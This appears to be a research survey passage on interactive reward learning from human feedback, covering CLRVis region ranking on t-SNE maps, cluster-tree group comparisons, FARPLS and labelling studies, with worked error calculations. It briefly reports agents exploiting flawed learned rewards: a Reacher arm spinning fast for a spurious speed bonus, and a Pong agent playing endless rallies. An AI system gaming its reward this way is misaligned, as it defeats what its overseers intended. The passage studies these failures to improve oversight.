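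Naming the clusters remains a matter of judgement. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, also studied Seaquest, using recordings of partly trained agents. A network turns stretches of play into a limited set of codes, and an algorithm groups the codes by how often one follows another and by the distance between them. The researchers adjusted the balance between the two until people could interpret the clusters. Of the ten Seaquest clusters, some have clear names such as "filling oxygen" and "moving left", but three share the name "exploration variety" and a fourth is called a "transition stage". None of the names refers to divers. In a maze game, the researchers found it hard to confirm by eye what one of the clusters meant. Tuning for readable clusters makes them easier to label, but it doesn't show that the agent's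 behaviour divides in the same way.

The approach remains a small part of its field. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists only three works that visualise an agent's internal representation, one of them by Ben Zrihem and colleagues. Researchers still draw such maps, however. *S2A2* (2026), a study of robots that use sound to handle objects, uses t-SNE to map two layers of each policy, one near the output and one in the middle. Each point represents a whole sequence of actions rather than a single moment, so a person labelling a region would be judging plans.

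*ORCAID* (2026) describes a tool that divides an agent's states into regions by explicit rules, without a map, and gives each region a simple formula for the agent's action. The user sets the pose of a simulated robot by hand, and the tool displays the robot, its region and the formula, so a person can check states that the agent never visited.

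## Teaching a reward by ranking regions of a t-SNE map

Researchers mapped the Atari agents after training, so a wrong name for a cluster had no effect on the agent. In CLRVis, the labeller's ranking of a region becomes part of the reward, so a mistake changes what the agent learns. Zhang and colleagues presented the system in 2022 at a workshop on human-in-the-loop learning at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Two of the four authors, Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, belonged to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley.

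### One round of labelling

Each round uses 2,000 states sampled from the agent's behaviour, which form 1,999,000 possible pairs.

The joined list for a state $s$ consists of $c(s)$, from the picture network, and $h(s)$, from the reward model. The picture network learned by contrastive training, which pushes the lists for dissimilar pictures apart as well as pulling those for similar pictures together. The squared distance between two states is the sum of the squared distances in the two parts:

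$$d(s,s')^2 = \lVert c(s)-c(s')\rVert^2 + \lVert h(s)-h(s')\rVert^2 .$$

Unless the program rescales the two parts, the one with the larger numbers has more influence on which states count as neighbours. PCA then cuts the joined list to 50 numbers, and it also gives more weight to that part. t-SNE draws the map at perplexity 30, so each state's effective neighbours make up about 1.5% of the sample.

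If the labeller divides the whole map into five regions of 400 states and ranks them, each of the ten pairs of regions gives 160,000 comparisons between states. The ranking therefore yields 1.6 million comparisons, or 80% of all possible pairs. But ranking five regions requires at most seven yes-or-no answers, so the labeller contributes only those answers and the outlines of the regions.

The extra comparisons may even do harm. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced the map with a cluster tree. They used far fewer pairs because training on every pair often left their agents stuck in poor behaviour.

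### Labelling time in three simulated tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested CLRVis on three tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In Reacher, a jointed arm must bring its tip to a target; in Cheetah, a two-legged figure must run forward; and in Swimmer, a chain of links must swim forward. They ran each task with five seeds, meaning five independent runs with different random choices.

The baseline was the method introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). It asks a person to compare two pieces of the agent's behaviour at a time and trains a reward model on the answers. Zhang and colleagues counted each baseline comparison as three seconds of the person's time. They estimated labelling time in CLRVis from one person, who timed themselves.

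| Task | CLRVis | Baseline | Baseline's comparisons, at three seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 1,330 seconds (22 minutes) | 3,345 seconds (56 minutes) | 1,115 |
| Cheetah | 1,800 seconds (30 minutes) | 12,489 seconds (3 hours 28 minutes) | 4,163 |
| Swimmer | No advantage | | |

The baseline took 2.5 times as much human time as CLRVis in Reacher and 6.9 times as much in Cheetah. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ranking regions can produce much better agents for the same amount of labelling time, at least in some simple tasks.

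The assumption of three seconds per comparison favours the baseline, because Christiano and colleagues' paid labellers averaged between three and five seconds. At five seconds, the ratios would rise to 4.2 and 11.6. Another choice in the test works against the baseline, which compares single states, whereas Christiano and colleagues showed people video clips lasting one or two seconds. When they tried single frames in their simulated robot tasks, performance fell sharply, and they report that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. People compared short clips almost as quickly as single frames.

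With 700 comparisons of clips, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in all eight of their robot tasks, including Reacher and Cheetah. At three to five seconds each, the comparisons would take 35 to 58 minutes. The two studies used different learning programs, so this time is not directly comparable with the 30 minutes for CLRVis. Still, much of the sevenfold difference in Cheetah could come from CLRVis's use of single states. Clips also show things that a still picture cannot, such as how fast a limb is moving. The method of ranking regions could be applied to a map of clips.

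### A labeller who recognises every mixed region

Most of these results come from the simulated labeller. It clusters the points on the map, then uses the task's known reward function to look up the true reward of every state. It discards any cluster in which the true reward varies widely and ranks the others by their average true reward.

A real labeller can't do either of these things, because someone who has looked at ten states in a region doesn't know how much the others vary and has to guess the average from those ten. The simulated labeller skips exactly those regions where good and bad states are mixed together on the map, so the test largely leaves out cases in which the map would mislead a person.

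Some errors remain because the rewards in regions that pass the test can overlap. Suppose two regions have average rewards of 0 and 1, and the rewards in each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The simulated labeller ranks the regions correctly, but about 8% of the resulting comparisons between individual states are wrong. These errors do little damage because they mostly involve states with similar rewards. A region where a few states are far worse than the rest is a more serious problem, but the variance check is most likely to remove regions of this kind.

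The experiments therefore estimate how much time CLRVis saves when the labeller never accepts a badly mixed region, and they leave out most of the time a person would need to spot such a region. Zhang and colleagues also collected labels from a real person, but only for two tasks with three seeds each. These trials show that a person can operate the system, but they are too few to show how often people accept mixed regions or how that affects the agent.

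### How the reward model shapes the map

CLRVis contains a loop, because the reward model helps to shape the map on which the person corrects it.

The loop can correct some of the reward model's mistakes. If the model scores a group of good states below a group of bad ones, the different scores help keep the two groups apart on the map, so the labeller can look at both and rank them correctly. A model that gives good and bad states the same score is much harder to correct. Their $h$ lists are then nearly equal, and if the states also look alike, they land in the same region. The labeller can only rank that region as a whole, and the ranking trains the model to keep scoring the two kinds alike.

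For example, a good state and a bad one might have pictures that differ slightly, so that the $c$ part of their squared distance is 1. If the reward model does not distinguish them, the $h$ part is 0 and the total is 1. With a curve width $\sigma$ of 1, t-SNE gives the bad state a weight of 0.61 as a neighbour of the good one. If the model had already learned the difference, the $h$ part might be 9 and the total 10, and the weight would fall to 0.007. The map would therefore separate the two states clearly only after the model had learned the difference that the labeller was supposed to teach it.

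The picture network provides some protection because it does not depend on the reward model's scores, so it can separate a good state from a bad one when they look clearly different. It helps least when the difference covers only a few pixels or doesn't show in a still picture.

The loop should also make later maps easier to label, because as the reward model improves, its part of the representation increasingly sorts states by what the labeller cares about. Benato, Gomes and colleagues (2020) found this kind of improvement in image classification. In *Semi-supervised deep learning based on label propagation in a 2D embedded space*, they trained an image network on a few labelled pictures and used t-SNE to map its features. A program then spread the labels to nearby points on the map, and they retrained the network on the enlarged set. Over several rounds both the labels and the features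 improved, although people had labelled only 1% to 5% of the pictures. *Iterative Pseudo-Labeling with Deep Feature Annotation and Confidence-Based Sampling* (2021) cites experiments in which spreading labels on a t-SNE map worked better than spreading them in the longer representation the map was made from.

A network that trains on its own wrong labels gets worse at classifying new pictures. Aparco-Cardenas, Gomes and colleagues (2025) call this confirmation bias in *Co-Training with Active Contrastive Learning and Meta-Pseudo-Labeling on 2D Projections*, and they train two networks to reduce it. The program draws a t-SNE map of each network's features and spreads labels across it, then passes the most confident 10% of the labels in each class to the other network. A person labels some of the pictures the program is least confident about. In tests on three sets of biological images, with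 5% of the pictures labelled, this method beat six others.

A version of CLRVis could use the same idea by training two reward models from different random starts, drawing a map from each, and using the labels from one map to train the other model. If one model confused a bad state with good ones, that state might still appear away from them on the other model's map. This would roughly double the labeller's work, and it would fail wherever both models made the same mistake.

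Asking a person only about doubtful cases can also leave a whole group of cases misclassified. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) describes a learner that looks for the best cut-off point between two classes on a line. It first gets labels for a small random sample, then always requests the label of the point nearest its current cut-off. If the random sample misses a certain group containing 5% of the points, the learner assigns that group the wrong class with full confidence and never requests a label from it. Even with unlimited labels, the learner ends up with an error of 5%, while the best cut-off has an error of 2.5%.

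### Five bad states in a region of a hundred

The cost of a mixed region is easy to calculate. Suppose that five of the 100 states in region A are bad, and that the labeller looks at ten of the 100 at random. The chance that none of the ten is bad is

$$\frac{\binom{95}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} = \frac{90\cdot 89\cdot 88\cdot 87\cdot 86}{100\cdot 99\cdot 98\cdot 97\cdot 96} \approx 0.58 .$$

More often than not, the labeller sees ten good states and ranks the region as good. The layout may not reveal the problem either, because t-SNE has to treat states of other kinds as neighbours of such a small group, and it can also hide how extreme an outlier is.

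Suppose the labeller ranks region A above region B, which contains 100 states that are all better than the five bad states in A. The ranking gives 10,000 comparisons, and every comparison involving the five bad states is wrong. There are 500 of these, so the overall error rate is 5%.

If the program had instead reversed 5% of the answers at random, each state in A would lose about five of its 100 comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting scores would put A above B by $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$. Random errors reduce the difference between the regions' scores, but the order stays correct.

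When all the errors fall on the same five states, nothing in the data contradicts them. Each bad state wins all 100 of its comparisons, as does each of the 95 good ones. To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the influence of a single odd answer. This doesn't help here because none of the wrong answers looks odd.

A standard accuracy test would also miss the problem. Researchers usually set some comparisons aside and check how many the trained reward model predicts correctly. If those comparisons come from the same ranking of regions, they contain the same mistakes, and a reward model that has learned the mistakes can score 100%.

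### When a small error ruins the agent

Even a properly measured test score of 95% would not guarantee a good agent. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model for Reacher on 52,326 comparisons derived from the true reward. It predicted 96.6% of new comparisons correctly, but the agent trained on it reached the target in only 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for an agent trained on the true reward. In a task where a robot has to scratch a person's itch, an agent trained on a reward model with 92.8% accuracy succeeded in 1% of attempts, compared with 97% for one trained on the true reward.

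The Reacher agent had learned to fold its arm and spin very fast. In the training data, states with high speed had slightly higher rewards on average, so the reward model gave a small bonus for speed. The agent then reached speeds far beyond any in the data, where that bonus outweighed everything else. Tien and colleagues used no maps, and their model's errors came from an accidental correlation rather than from mixed regions. But the result applies to any reward model, because training pushes the agent toward states with high predicted reward, and the model's overall accuracy does not show whether its errors lie in the states the agent will reach.

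In their experiments, adding several kinds of random noise to the preferences also made the agents much worse, although test accuracy stayed high. The calculation above shows that random errors preserve the order of two regions, but a neural network has to learn far more than that order.

Whether the five states do serious damage depends on how the agent learns. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed this question mathematically for a simplified type of policy and tested the implications on language models. A bad output that scores higher than the best one can draw the policy towards it. A bad output that scores only moderately well can still delay learning if it starts out more likely than the best output. An error on an output that the policy almost never produces has little effect. Scoring a mediocre output too low can even help, because it can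 stop the policy from settling on that output.

By this reasoning, five overrated states may be harmless if the agent seldom reaches them. But this protection weakens as training continues. Shang and colleagues' proof requires the initial probability of the misjudged outputs to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

Repeated rounds of labelling offer some protection. If the agent seeks out the overrated states, they become more common in the next sample. Once they make up 20 of the 100 states in their region, the chance that ten randomly chosen states include none of them falls from 58% to about 10%, and at 50 of the 100 it is below 0.1%. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, rather than throughout, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played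 endless rallies. In a simulator, a labeller can wait until a mistake becomes common enough to notice. Waiting is unsafe if the agent works in the real world and a single visit to a bad state causes harm.

### Random audits and what they cost

A labeller can catch more mixed regions by checking states that the program picks at random. The 58% calculation doesn't apply to points that people choose while browsing a map, because they choose them for reasons such as a central position or a convenient gap around the point.

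In *Scaling up instance annotation via label propagation*, Papadopoulos, Weber and Torralba (2021) built such checks into a system for outlining objects in photographs. A network proposes the outlines and a program arranges them in a tree of clusters. People check a few randomly chosen outlines from a cluster, spending less than two seconds on each. The program accepts the whole cluster if nearly all are right and rejects it if nearly all are wrong. Otherwise it splits the cluster in two and people check the parts. The system produced a million outlines with 290 hours of human work, about 76 times faster than drawing them by hand.

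Two seconds is a reasonable guess for a glance at one state in CLRVis. At that speed, an audit of a region with five bad states in 100 would cost the following:

| Random states viewed | Chance of missing all five | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 20 seconds |
| 20 | 32% | 40 seconds |
| 30 | 16% | 60 seconds |
| 45 | 5% | 90 seconds |

Viewing 45 states in each of five regions would take 450 seconds per round. That is about a third of the 1,330 seconds that CLRVis used for Reacher, so audits in several rounds could use up the time saved there. CLRVis saved almost three hours on Cheetah, which leaves much more time for audits. Some of the audit also replaces browsing that the labeller would have done anyway. The labeller can stop at the first bad state, which in this example turns up after 17 views on average, so it is mainly the good regions that need all 45 views.

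A sample with no bad states is weaker evidence that a region is good than it seems. If ten random states from a region of 100 are all good, the usual 95% confidence limit still allows for as many as 24 bad states in the region. Rare states are harder to find in larger regions. If 2,000 states are split equally into five regions, each region has 400. If only five of those 400 are bad, a random sample of 45 will miss all five 55% of the time.

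The standard for accepting a region also has to suit the purpose. In their first simulated experiments, Papadopoulos and colleagues accepted a cluster when 85% of its outlines were correct. That is sensible for photographs, where a few bad outlines do little harm, but by that standard a region with 5% bad states would pass. If those states are dangerous, even one should stop the labeller from ranking the region as a whole.

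Finding one bad state does not show where the others are. The labeller can remove that state, discard the region as the simulated labeller did, or split the region and audit each part. Dasgupta and Hsu use random checks to decide which clusters to split, and concentrate on those that look most mixed. They point out that this can go wrong. Suppose two clusters each contain half the data, and the minority class makes up 5% of the first and 50% of the second. Their method sends ten times as many questions to the second cluster. If no split can improve the second, but splitting the first would remove all its errors, spreading the questions evenly works better. A labeller with limited time could make the same mistake by auditing only regions that look mixed when the five bad states are in one that looks clean.

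## Comparing groups of behaviours in a cluster tree

A region in CLRVis can hold hundreds of states, most of which the labeller never sees. Kompatscher and colleagues group short video clips in a cluster tree and make the groups small enough for the labeller to watch every clip. The labeller picks two groups, watches them side by side, and chooses the one closer to the behaviour they want. Each choice is used to train a reward model, as in CLRVis.

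### Measuring the distance between two clips

Each clip lasts one second and has 30 frames. The system records the agent's state in every frame. For a simulated robot, the state consists of joint angles and positions and can easily have 20 numbers, which makes a clip a list of 600 numbers.

Comparing two clips frame by frame works badly, because two robots may make the same movement at slightly different moments. Dynamic time warping solves this by letting one clip pause while the other catches up. For clips with frames $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and $y_1, y_2, \dots$, it fills in a table whose entry $D(i,j)$ is the cost of the best match between the first $i$ frames of one and the first $j$ frames of the other:

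$$D(i,j) = \lVert x_i - y_j\rVert + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\} .$$

The three options in the brackets advance only the first clip, only the second, or both. The last entry in the table is the distance between the clips. Suppose a leg's angle goes through 0, 0, 10, 20, 10 in one clip and 0, 10, 20, 10, 10 in another. The frame-by-frame differences add up to 30, but the warped distance is zero because the leg makes the same swing in both clips, one frame earlier in the second.

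The method discards timing, which sometimes matters to the labeller. A robot's height might be recorded as 1 when it stands and 0 when it lies on the ground. A robot that falls at once might then give 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and one that stays up until the last frame might give 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. The warped distance between these sequences is also zero. The other numbers in a real state, such as joint angles, would usually separate the two clips somewhat, but a labeller teaching a robot to stand should still expect early and late falls to end up close together.

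### The tree and the suggested comparisons

The program clusters the clips hierarchically and draws the tree as concentric rings. The innermost segments are single clips, and each ring further out shows larger groups. Clicking a segment selects every clip under it. A second panel then plays the clips of the two selected groups. Before answering, the labeller can remove a clip that doesn't belong, such as a falling robot among walking ones, or move it to the other group.

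Curved lines cross the middle of the rings. Coloured lines join clips that the labeller has already compared, and their colours show which clip they preferred. Grey lines mark suggested comparisons to make next. The chart leaves out the reward model's predictions so that they don't sway the labeller.

The suggestions come from three reward networks with different random starts. For any two clips, the program measures how much the three networks' predictions vary. It averages this variance over pairs with one clip from each group ($v_{\text{between}}$) and over pairs within a group ($v_{\text{within}}$), and scores the two groups $g_1$ and $g_2$ as

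$$s(g_1,g_2) = \frac{v_{\text{between}}}{r\,v_{\text{within}}+\varepsilon}, \qquad r = \frac{\max(|g_1|,|g_2|)}{\min(|g_1|,|g_2|)} ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With variances of 0.6 between the groups and 0.2 within them, two groups of eight score 3, while a group of eight and a group of four score 1.5. The program suggests the groups with the highest score.

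A low $v_{\text{within}}$ shows that the networks agree about the clips in a group, but all three can agree and be wrong. If every network rates a few bad clips as highly as the good ones, the score treats the group as uniform, which makes the group more likely to be suggested. The labeller then has to spot the bad clips when viewing them.

The labeller can also ignore the suggestions and explore the tree. Kompatscher and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a robot learning to walk. At first most clips show it falling, and the obvious judgement is that standing is better than lying on the ground. If the reward model is trained only on this judgement, the robot will learn to stand still. The labeller also needs to find less obvious comparisons, such as crawling forward versus lying still.

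The researchers used the interface to teach three simulated robots movements for which no reward function existed. A two-legged figure learned to stand up from 601 preferences in about 35 minutes, a walker learned the splits from 616 in 40 minutes, and a one-legged hopper learned a double backflip from 1,032 in 34 minutes. Each preference took between 2 and 4 seconds. Christiano and colleagues had taught the hopper a single backflip from 900 pairwise comparisons in under an hour, or less than 4 seconds each, so only the double backflip result suggests that the interface clearly saved time.

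### Tree groups against scatterplot groups

Before settling on the tree, the researchers compared it with PCA and t-SNE, using the same warped distances for all three. For the two projections, a clustering algorithm formed groups on the flat scatterplot, while the tree's groups were used directly. They then used the task's true reward to measure how much the clips in each group varied in quality, since this variance needs to be low for a labeller to give a whole group one verdict.

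Over ten runs of one environment, groups from the tree varied less than groups from the PCA plot ($t = 6.54$, $p = 0.0001$) or the t-SNE plot ($t = 4.47$, $p = 0.0016$). In these paired tests, $t$ is the average difference divided by its standard error, so a $t$ of 4.47 means that the average difference was about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the paired differences across the ten runs. The tree's advantage was therefore consistent, but these results don't show whether it was large.

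The result agrees with the general case for clustering before projection. But all ten runs used the same environment, so they sample only its randomness and give a single example of how reward relates to movement. In another task, the reward might depend on a detail that barely affects the warped distances, such as whether a gripper is touching an object. The tree would then mix good and bad clips too, and could lose its advantage.

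The test also provides little evidence about CLRVis in particular, because the CLRVis map also uses the reward model, whereas the t-SNE plot in this test used only the distances between movements. Nor does the test show how well people would have chosen groups with a lasso, since an algorithm drew the groups on the scatterplots. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026), a later overview by one of the researchers, describes the tree as using a t-SNE embedding, but in the 2025 paper t-SNE is the alternative that performed worse.

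### How many pairs to draw from one judgement

When the labeller prefers a group of $m$ clips to a group of $n$, the program could record all $m \times n$ pairs, as CLRVis does. Kompatscher and colleagues tried this, and their agents often got stuck in local optima, where no small change improves the behaviour but it is still far from the best. They blame overfitting, in which the reward model fits the recorded pairs too closely and learns a poor reward. Their program therefore draws only $\max(m,n)$ pairs, including every clip at least once, so two groups of eight give 8 pairs instead of 64.

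Drawing fewer pairs changes how much each judgement counts. If the labeller makes one comparison between groups of 20 and another between groups of two, using all pairs gives 400 from the first and 4 from the second, so the first has a hundred times the weight. The smaller sample gives 20 and 2, so the first has ten times the weight. The pairs from one broad judgement are then less likely to overwhelm a careful judgement about two unusual clips.

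Suppose two groups of eight clips are compared, and one clip is much worse than its group's verdict implies. That clip makes 8 of 64 pairs wrong if every clip is paired with every clip in the other group, or 1 of 8 if each clip is used once. The share is 12.5% either way, but later comparisons can outweigh one wrong pair more easily than eight that all point in the same direction. The benefit of using fewer pairs is smaller when the groups differ in size. If eight clips are compared with two, each clip in the smaller group has to appear in about four of the eight pairs, so one misplaced clip there affects about half of them.

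OpenAI handled a similar problem differently when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and nine answers give 36 pairs. As Shi recounts, OpenAI kept all the pairs but grouped those from the same prompt into a single training item, which reduced overfitting.

### Simulated labellers in six tasks

Kompatscher and colleagues then compared three simulated labellers in six tasks, with five runs of each. The first answered pairwise comparisons chosen by active learning. The second compared groups of at most eight clips, always following the program's suggestions. The third chose its own groups, to imitate a person exploring the tree. All three judged the clips by their true rewards plus random noise, and the two that compared groups skipped a comparison when the groups' rewards overlapped a lot. The table gives the average true reward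 of the trained agents, where higher is better, and the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Task | Pairs | Suggested groups | Self-chosen groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 ± 471 | 1,754 ± 851 | 2,053 ± 443 |
| Cheetah | 579 ± 195 | 1,372 ± 799 | 1,269 ± 1,583 |
| Walker | 92 ± 155 | 118 ± 268 | 603 ± 642 |
| Reacher | −280 ± 110 | −239 ± 78 | −202 ± 49 |
| MountainCar | 18,059 ± 389 | 18,363 ± 263 | 18,259 ± 261 |
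| GridWorld | 762 ± 85 | 712 ± 23 | 770 ± 31 |

Self-chosen groups beat pairs in every task, although by very little in the last two. To combine the tasks, the researchers rescaled the rewards so that the middle half of the results spanned 1. They report that self-chosen groups gave a 69.3% higher average reward than pairs ($p = 0.009$). Suggested groups gave 41.3% more than pairs, and self-chosen groups gave 28.0% more than suggested ones, but neither difference was statistically significant.

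These percentages are probably differences on the rescaled axis. They fit together exactly as differences, since 69.3 minus 41.3 is 28.0, but not as ratios, since 1.693 divided by 1.413 is 1.20, an advantage of 20%. If they are differences, self-chosen groups improved the reward by 0.69 of the spread of the middle half of the results. That is a sizeable gain, but it doesn't mean that the agents earned 69% more.

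The third simulated labeller picks groups by their true average returns, which no person would know, and spreads its comparisons evenly from the worst behaviours to the best. A person would first have to find the good and bad groups in a chart that shows no rewards, then estimate their averages by watching clips, although Kompatscher and colleagues argue that a person who explores the tree can perceive these averages. The labeller that answers pairwise comparisons uses the true reward only to answer them, while the third labeller also uses it to choose the comparisons. Part of the gain may therefore come from knowing exactly which comparisons are useful.

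Comparing groups also produced more training data. Labellers gave on average 400 preferences with pairs, 690 with self-chosen groups and 1,209 with suggested groups. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the same number of preferences for each method, self-chosen groups reached a rescaled reward of 0.92 and pairs reached 0.58. This difference was no longer significant ($p = 0.078$). Suggested groups fell to about zero, significantly below pairs. A preference from a suggested group was therefore less useful for training, on average, than one from a pair that active learning had picked individually.

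The simulated labellers also made slightly fewer errors with groups, because random misperceptions partly cancel out. Suppose two clips differ in reward by 1 and the labeller judges each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. The labeller will pick the wrong clip about 24% of the time. With two uniform groups of eight, the error in each group's average shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{8}$, and the labeller will pick the wrong group only about 2% of the time. If the clips within each group also differ in quality, some pairs of clips will be ranked wrongly even when the groups are ranked correctly. Grouping therefore helps most when single clips are hard to judge and the groups are uniform, and it can increase errors when single clips are easy to judge and the groups are mixed. Kompatscher and colleagues acknowledge that outliers could in theory raise the error rate, and they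 call for research into when this happens.

### Ten experts and a hopping robot

The researchers also tested the interface on ten people who had worked with reinforcement learning for at least a year. After 30 minutes of training, each person used both the tree and ordinary pairwise comparison to teach the hopper to move to the right, with height as a tiebreaker. To help make the comparison fair, the researchers varied the order of the tools between participants and gave each tool seven three-minute rounds. They told participants to follow the suggestions two thirds of the time when using the tree.

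| Measure | Pairs | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of preferences in 21 minutes | 204 | 381 |
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average true reward of the trained hopper | 648 | 1,043 |

The experts gave 86.7% more preferences with the tree than with pairs, and nine of the ten gave more. But one human judgement can yield several preferences with the tree and only one with pairs. If the average comparison of groups produced four pairs, the 381 preferences given with the tree would represent about 95 judgements. The simulation with equal numbers of preferences suggests that the two kinds may not be equally informative.

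The tree's lower error rate is encouraging, since mixed groups could easily have raised it. There were still about 41 wrong preferences per person with the tree, compared with 26 for pairs.

The hoppers' average reward was 60.9% higher with the tree, but Kompatscher and colleagues say the sample is too small to claim statistical significance. Seven of the ten experts got a better hopper with the tree. If the tools were equally good, seven or more would do so 17% of the time. The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence's announcement, *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, leads with a 60% improvement and mentions further down that the number of test subjects was limited.

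Individual results varied widely. The four best hoppers were all trained with the tree, and the best got a reward of more than 2,500. But some experts trained worse hoppers with the tree than with pairs, even though they gave more preferences. The researchers conclude that the tool takes skill and effort to use, and that people who work too quickly or too broadly can add a lot of noise to the training data. The experts rated the tree as more efficient and useful than pairs, but harder to use. Even the expert whose hopper got the highest reward found the tree more mentally demanding.

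Kompatscher and colleagues advise showing fewer than 200 behaviours per round and working with well-trained, attentive people. Watching 200 one-second clips would take 3 minutes and 20 seconds, slightly longer than a round in the study, so a labeller can see nearly all of them. The tree covers less than a CLRVis map, but labellers have a better chance of catching a bad clip. They also can't see what a group contains until they click on it, and one expert suggested adding previews that appear under the mouse pointer.

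### A behaviour map for choosing reward weights

*Interactive Reward Tuning* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also uses a two-dimensional map of behaviours, but to help a person set the weights in a reward function. The system assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known terms. For a walker that should do the splits, the terms are the angle between the thighs, closeness to the ground, straight legs and a straight torso. The system first trains a policy that can act on any combination of weights. It then samples many combinations, records the resulting behaviours, and places them on a t-SNE map according to their warped distances.

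The user selects points on the map and sees example videos, the weights behind them, and a chart of how each measurement changes over time. A band on the chart shows the spread of the selected behaviours. A narrow band suggests that the videos represent the whole selection, while a wide one is a reason to look further. The user can therefore spot mixed regions more easily than with a lasso alone, but only through the measurements on the chart.

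In the researchers' example, the map shows two clusters. In the larger one, the walker keeps its body straight and falls over, and the bands are narrow. In the other, it attempts the splits, but the bands are wider and the videos show that the torso ends up on the ground and the legs stay bent. The user filters out both mistakes by setting limits on the torso's height and the joint angles, then picks from the few behaviours that remain. Because the user relies on these measurements for the final sorting and on the map only for a starting point, a misleading cluster would waste some time or hide a good behaviour, but it would not put hundreds of wrong labels into the training data.

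Shi and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users. They scattered 200 points at random on a plane, chose one as the target, and defined each behaviour's value by how close it was to the target on that plane. The simulated user repeatedly picked the better of two clusters. After 15 queries, this method reached a value of 0.954 out of 1, compared with 0.929 for pairwise comparisons. Under a second model of human error, the values were 0.972 and 0.904. Since the map defines the values, it cannot be wrong in this test. The results show that narrowing down clusters is an efficient way to search a faithful map, but the test did not measure how much a t-SNE map's distortions would worsen the search.

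### Clusters that only set the order of questions

A more cautious design uses clusters to choose pairs of clips, and people make every judgement by comparing the two clips in a pair. Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) built such a system, *FARPLS*, for videos of a robot arm that picks up a can and places it in a bin. They first watched 12 people label 36 pairs each. Some changed their criteria halfway through, when they learned what the robot could do. One person thought that knocking a can over was a serious failure, then saw the robot pick up a fallen can. People also missed details, such as a slight collision between the can and the table.

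FARPLS computes measurements related to safety, efficiency and quality, and clusters the videos by how these change over time, again using dynamic time warping. It first shows pairs from clusters the labeller has not yet seen, so that labellers encounter the full range of behaviours before they settle on criteria. Buttons let the labeller jump to key moments such as collisions. For each video, the system also charts the measurement that is the most standard deviations from the average. This can reveal things that are hard or impossible to see in the video, such as the force of a contact.

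In a test with 42 people, half used FARPLS and half used a plain interface. Each person labelled 105 pairs, ten of which appeared twice as a check.

| Measure | Plain interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer the second time | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Self-rated mental effort, from 1 to 7 | 3.28 | 3.00 |

The gain in consistency and the 39% extra time were significant, but the difference in mental effort was not. Consistency is a limited measure, because a person who ignores collisions every time would score 100%. People who used FARPLS were about as likely as the others to feel that they were overlooking details. The system differed from the plain interface in several ways, including reminders to take a break, so the study can't show how much the clusters contributed. The labellers rated the early variety 6.24 out of 7 for how much it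 helped them get to know the task.

The outlier chart would also be useful with a tree or a map. A program could flag the clip in each selected group that differs most from the others in some measurement, so the labeller would know which one to check first.

### Reward learning in 2026

Shi compares six interfaces for human feedback. Only CLRVis and the cluster tree give the labeller an overview of many behaviours, while the others show a pair or a short list. DxHF, for example, breaks two language model answers into factual claims and links corresponding claims, so that people can compare long texts more easily.

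Two other papers from 2026 also do without an overview. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, people compare two clips at a time and record the reasons for their choice, and the reward model learns from both. A reason could clarify an ambiguous preference, for example by showing that someone chose a clip because the robot kept its distance from an obstacle and not because it was faster.

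*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) replaces the person with a vision-language model that ranks several behaviours at once. Training on the probability of the whole ranking did better than a matched method in one comparison, with $p = 0.045$ over five runs and no correction for multiple comparisons. This evidence is thin, but the approach addresses the problem that pairs from one ranking are not independent judgements, which led Kompatscher and colleagues to discard most of their pairs.

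## Experiments on people who label data from maps

The simulated labellers used to test CLRVis and the cluster tree had access to the true reward of every state, and the tests with real people compared complete systems. Neither kind of test shows which points a person looks at or overlooks on a map, or whether someone else would see the same groups. Researchers in data visualisation have studied these questions with people who label digits, countries and other everyday data.

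### People against active learning

*Comparing Visual-Interactive Labeling with Active Learning* (Bernard, Hutter and colleagues, 2018) compared people with algorithms at choosing which images of handwritten digits to label. The 16 participants, who chose from a map, had at least a bachelor's degree and knew about visualisation, data mining or machine learning. They could use four projections, with t-SNE as the default. Unlabelled digits appeared as crosses, so participants had to choose by position. When they clicked a cross, the program revealed the image and supplied the correct label. It then retrained five classifiers (programs that sort the images into digits) and measured how many digits in a separate test set they got right.

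The researchers ran 16 active-learning strategies on the same task. Most select items that the current classifiers label with low confidence. The smallest-margin strategy, for example, selects the item whose two most likely classes are closest in probability. It would choose an image with a 40% chance of being a 4 and a 38% chance of being a 9 over one with a 90% chance of being a 1.

On the easy task, which had only zeros and ones, the classifiers' accuracy after 20 labels was 0.96 when people chose the items and 0.85 when active learning did. On the hard task, which had all ten digits, the figures were 0.42 and 0.35. For comparison, a program made near-optimal choices by trying every remaining item with its true label and keeping the one that raised accuracy most. This reached 0.70 on the hard task, so people closed only a fifth of the gap between active learning and the near-optimal choices.

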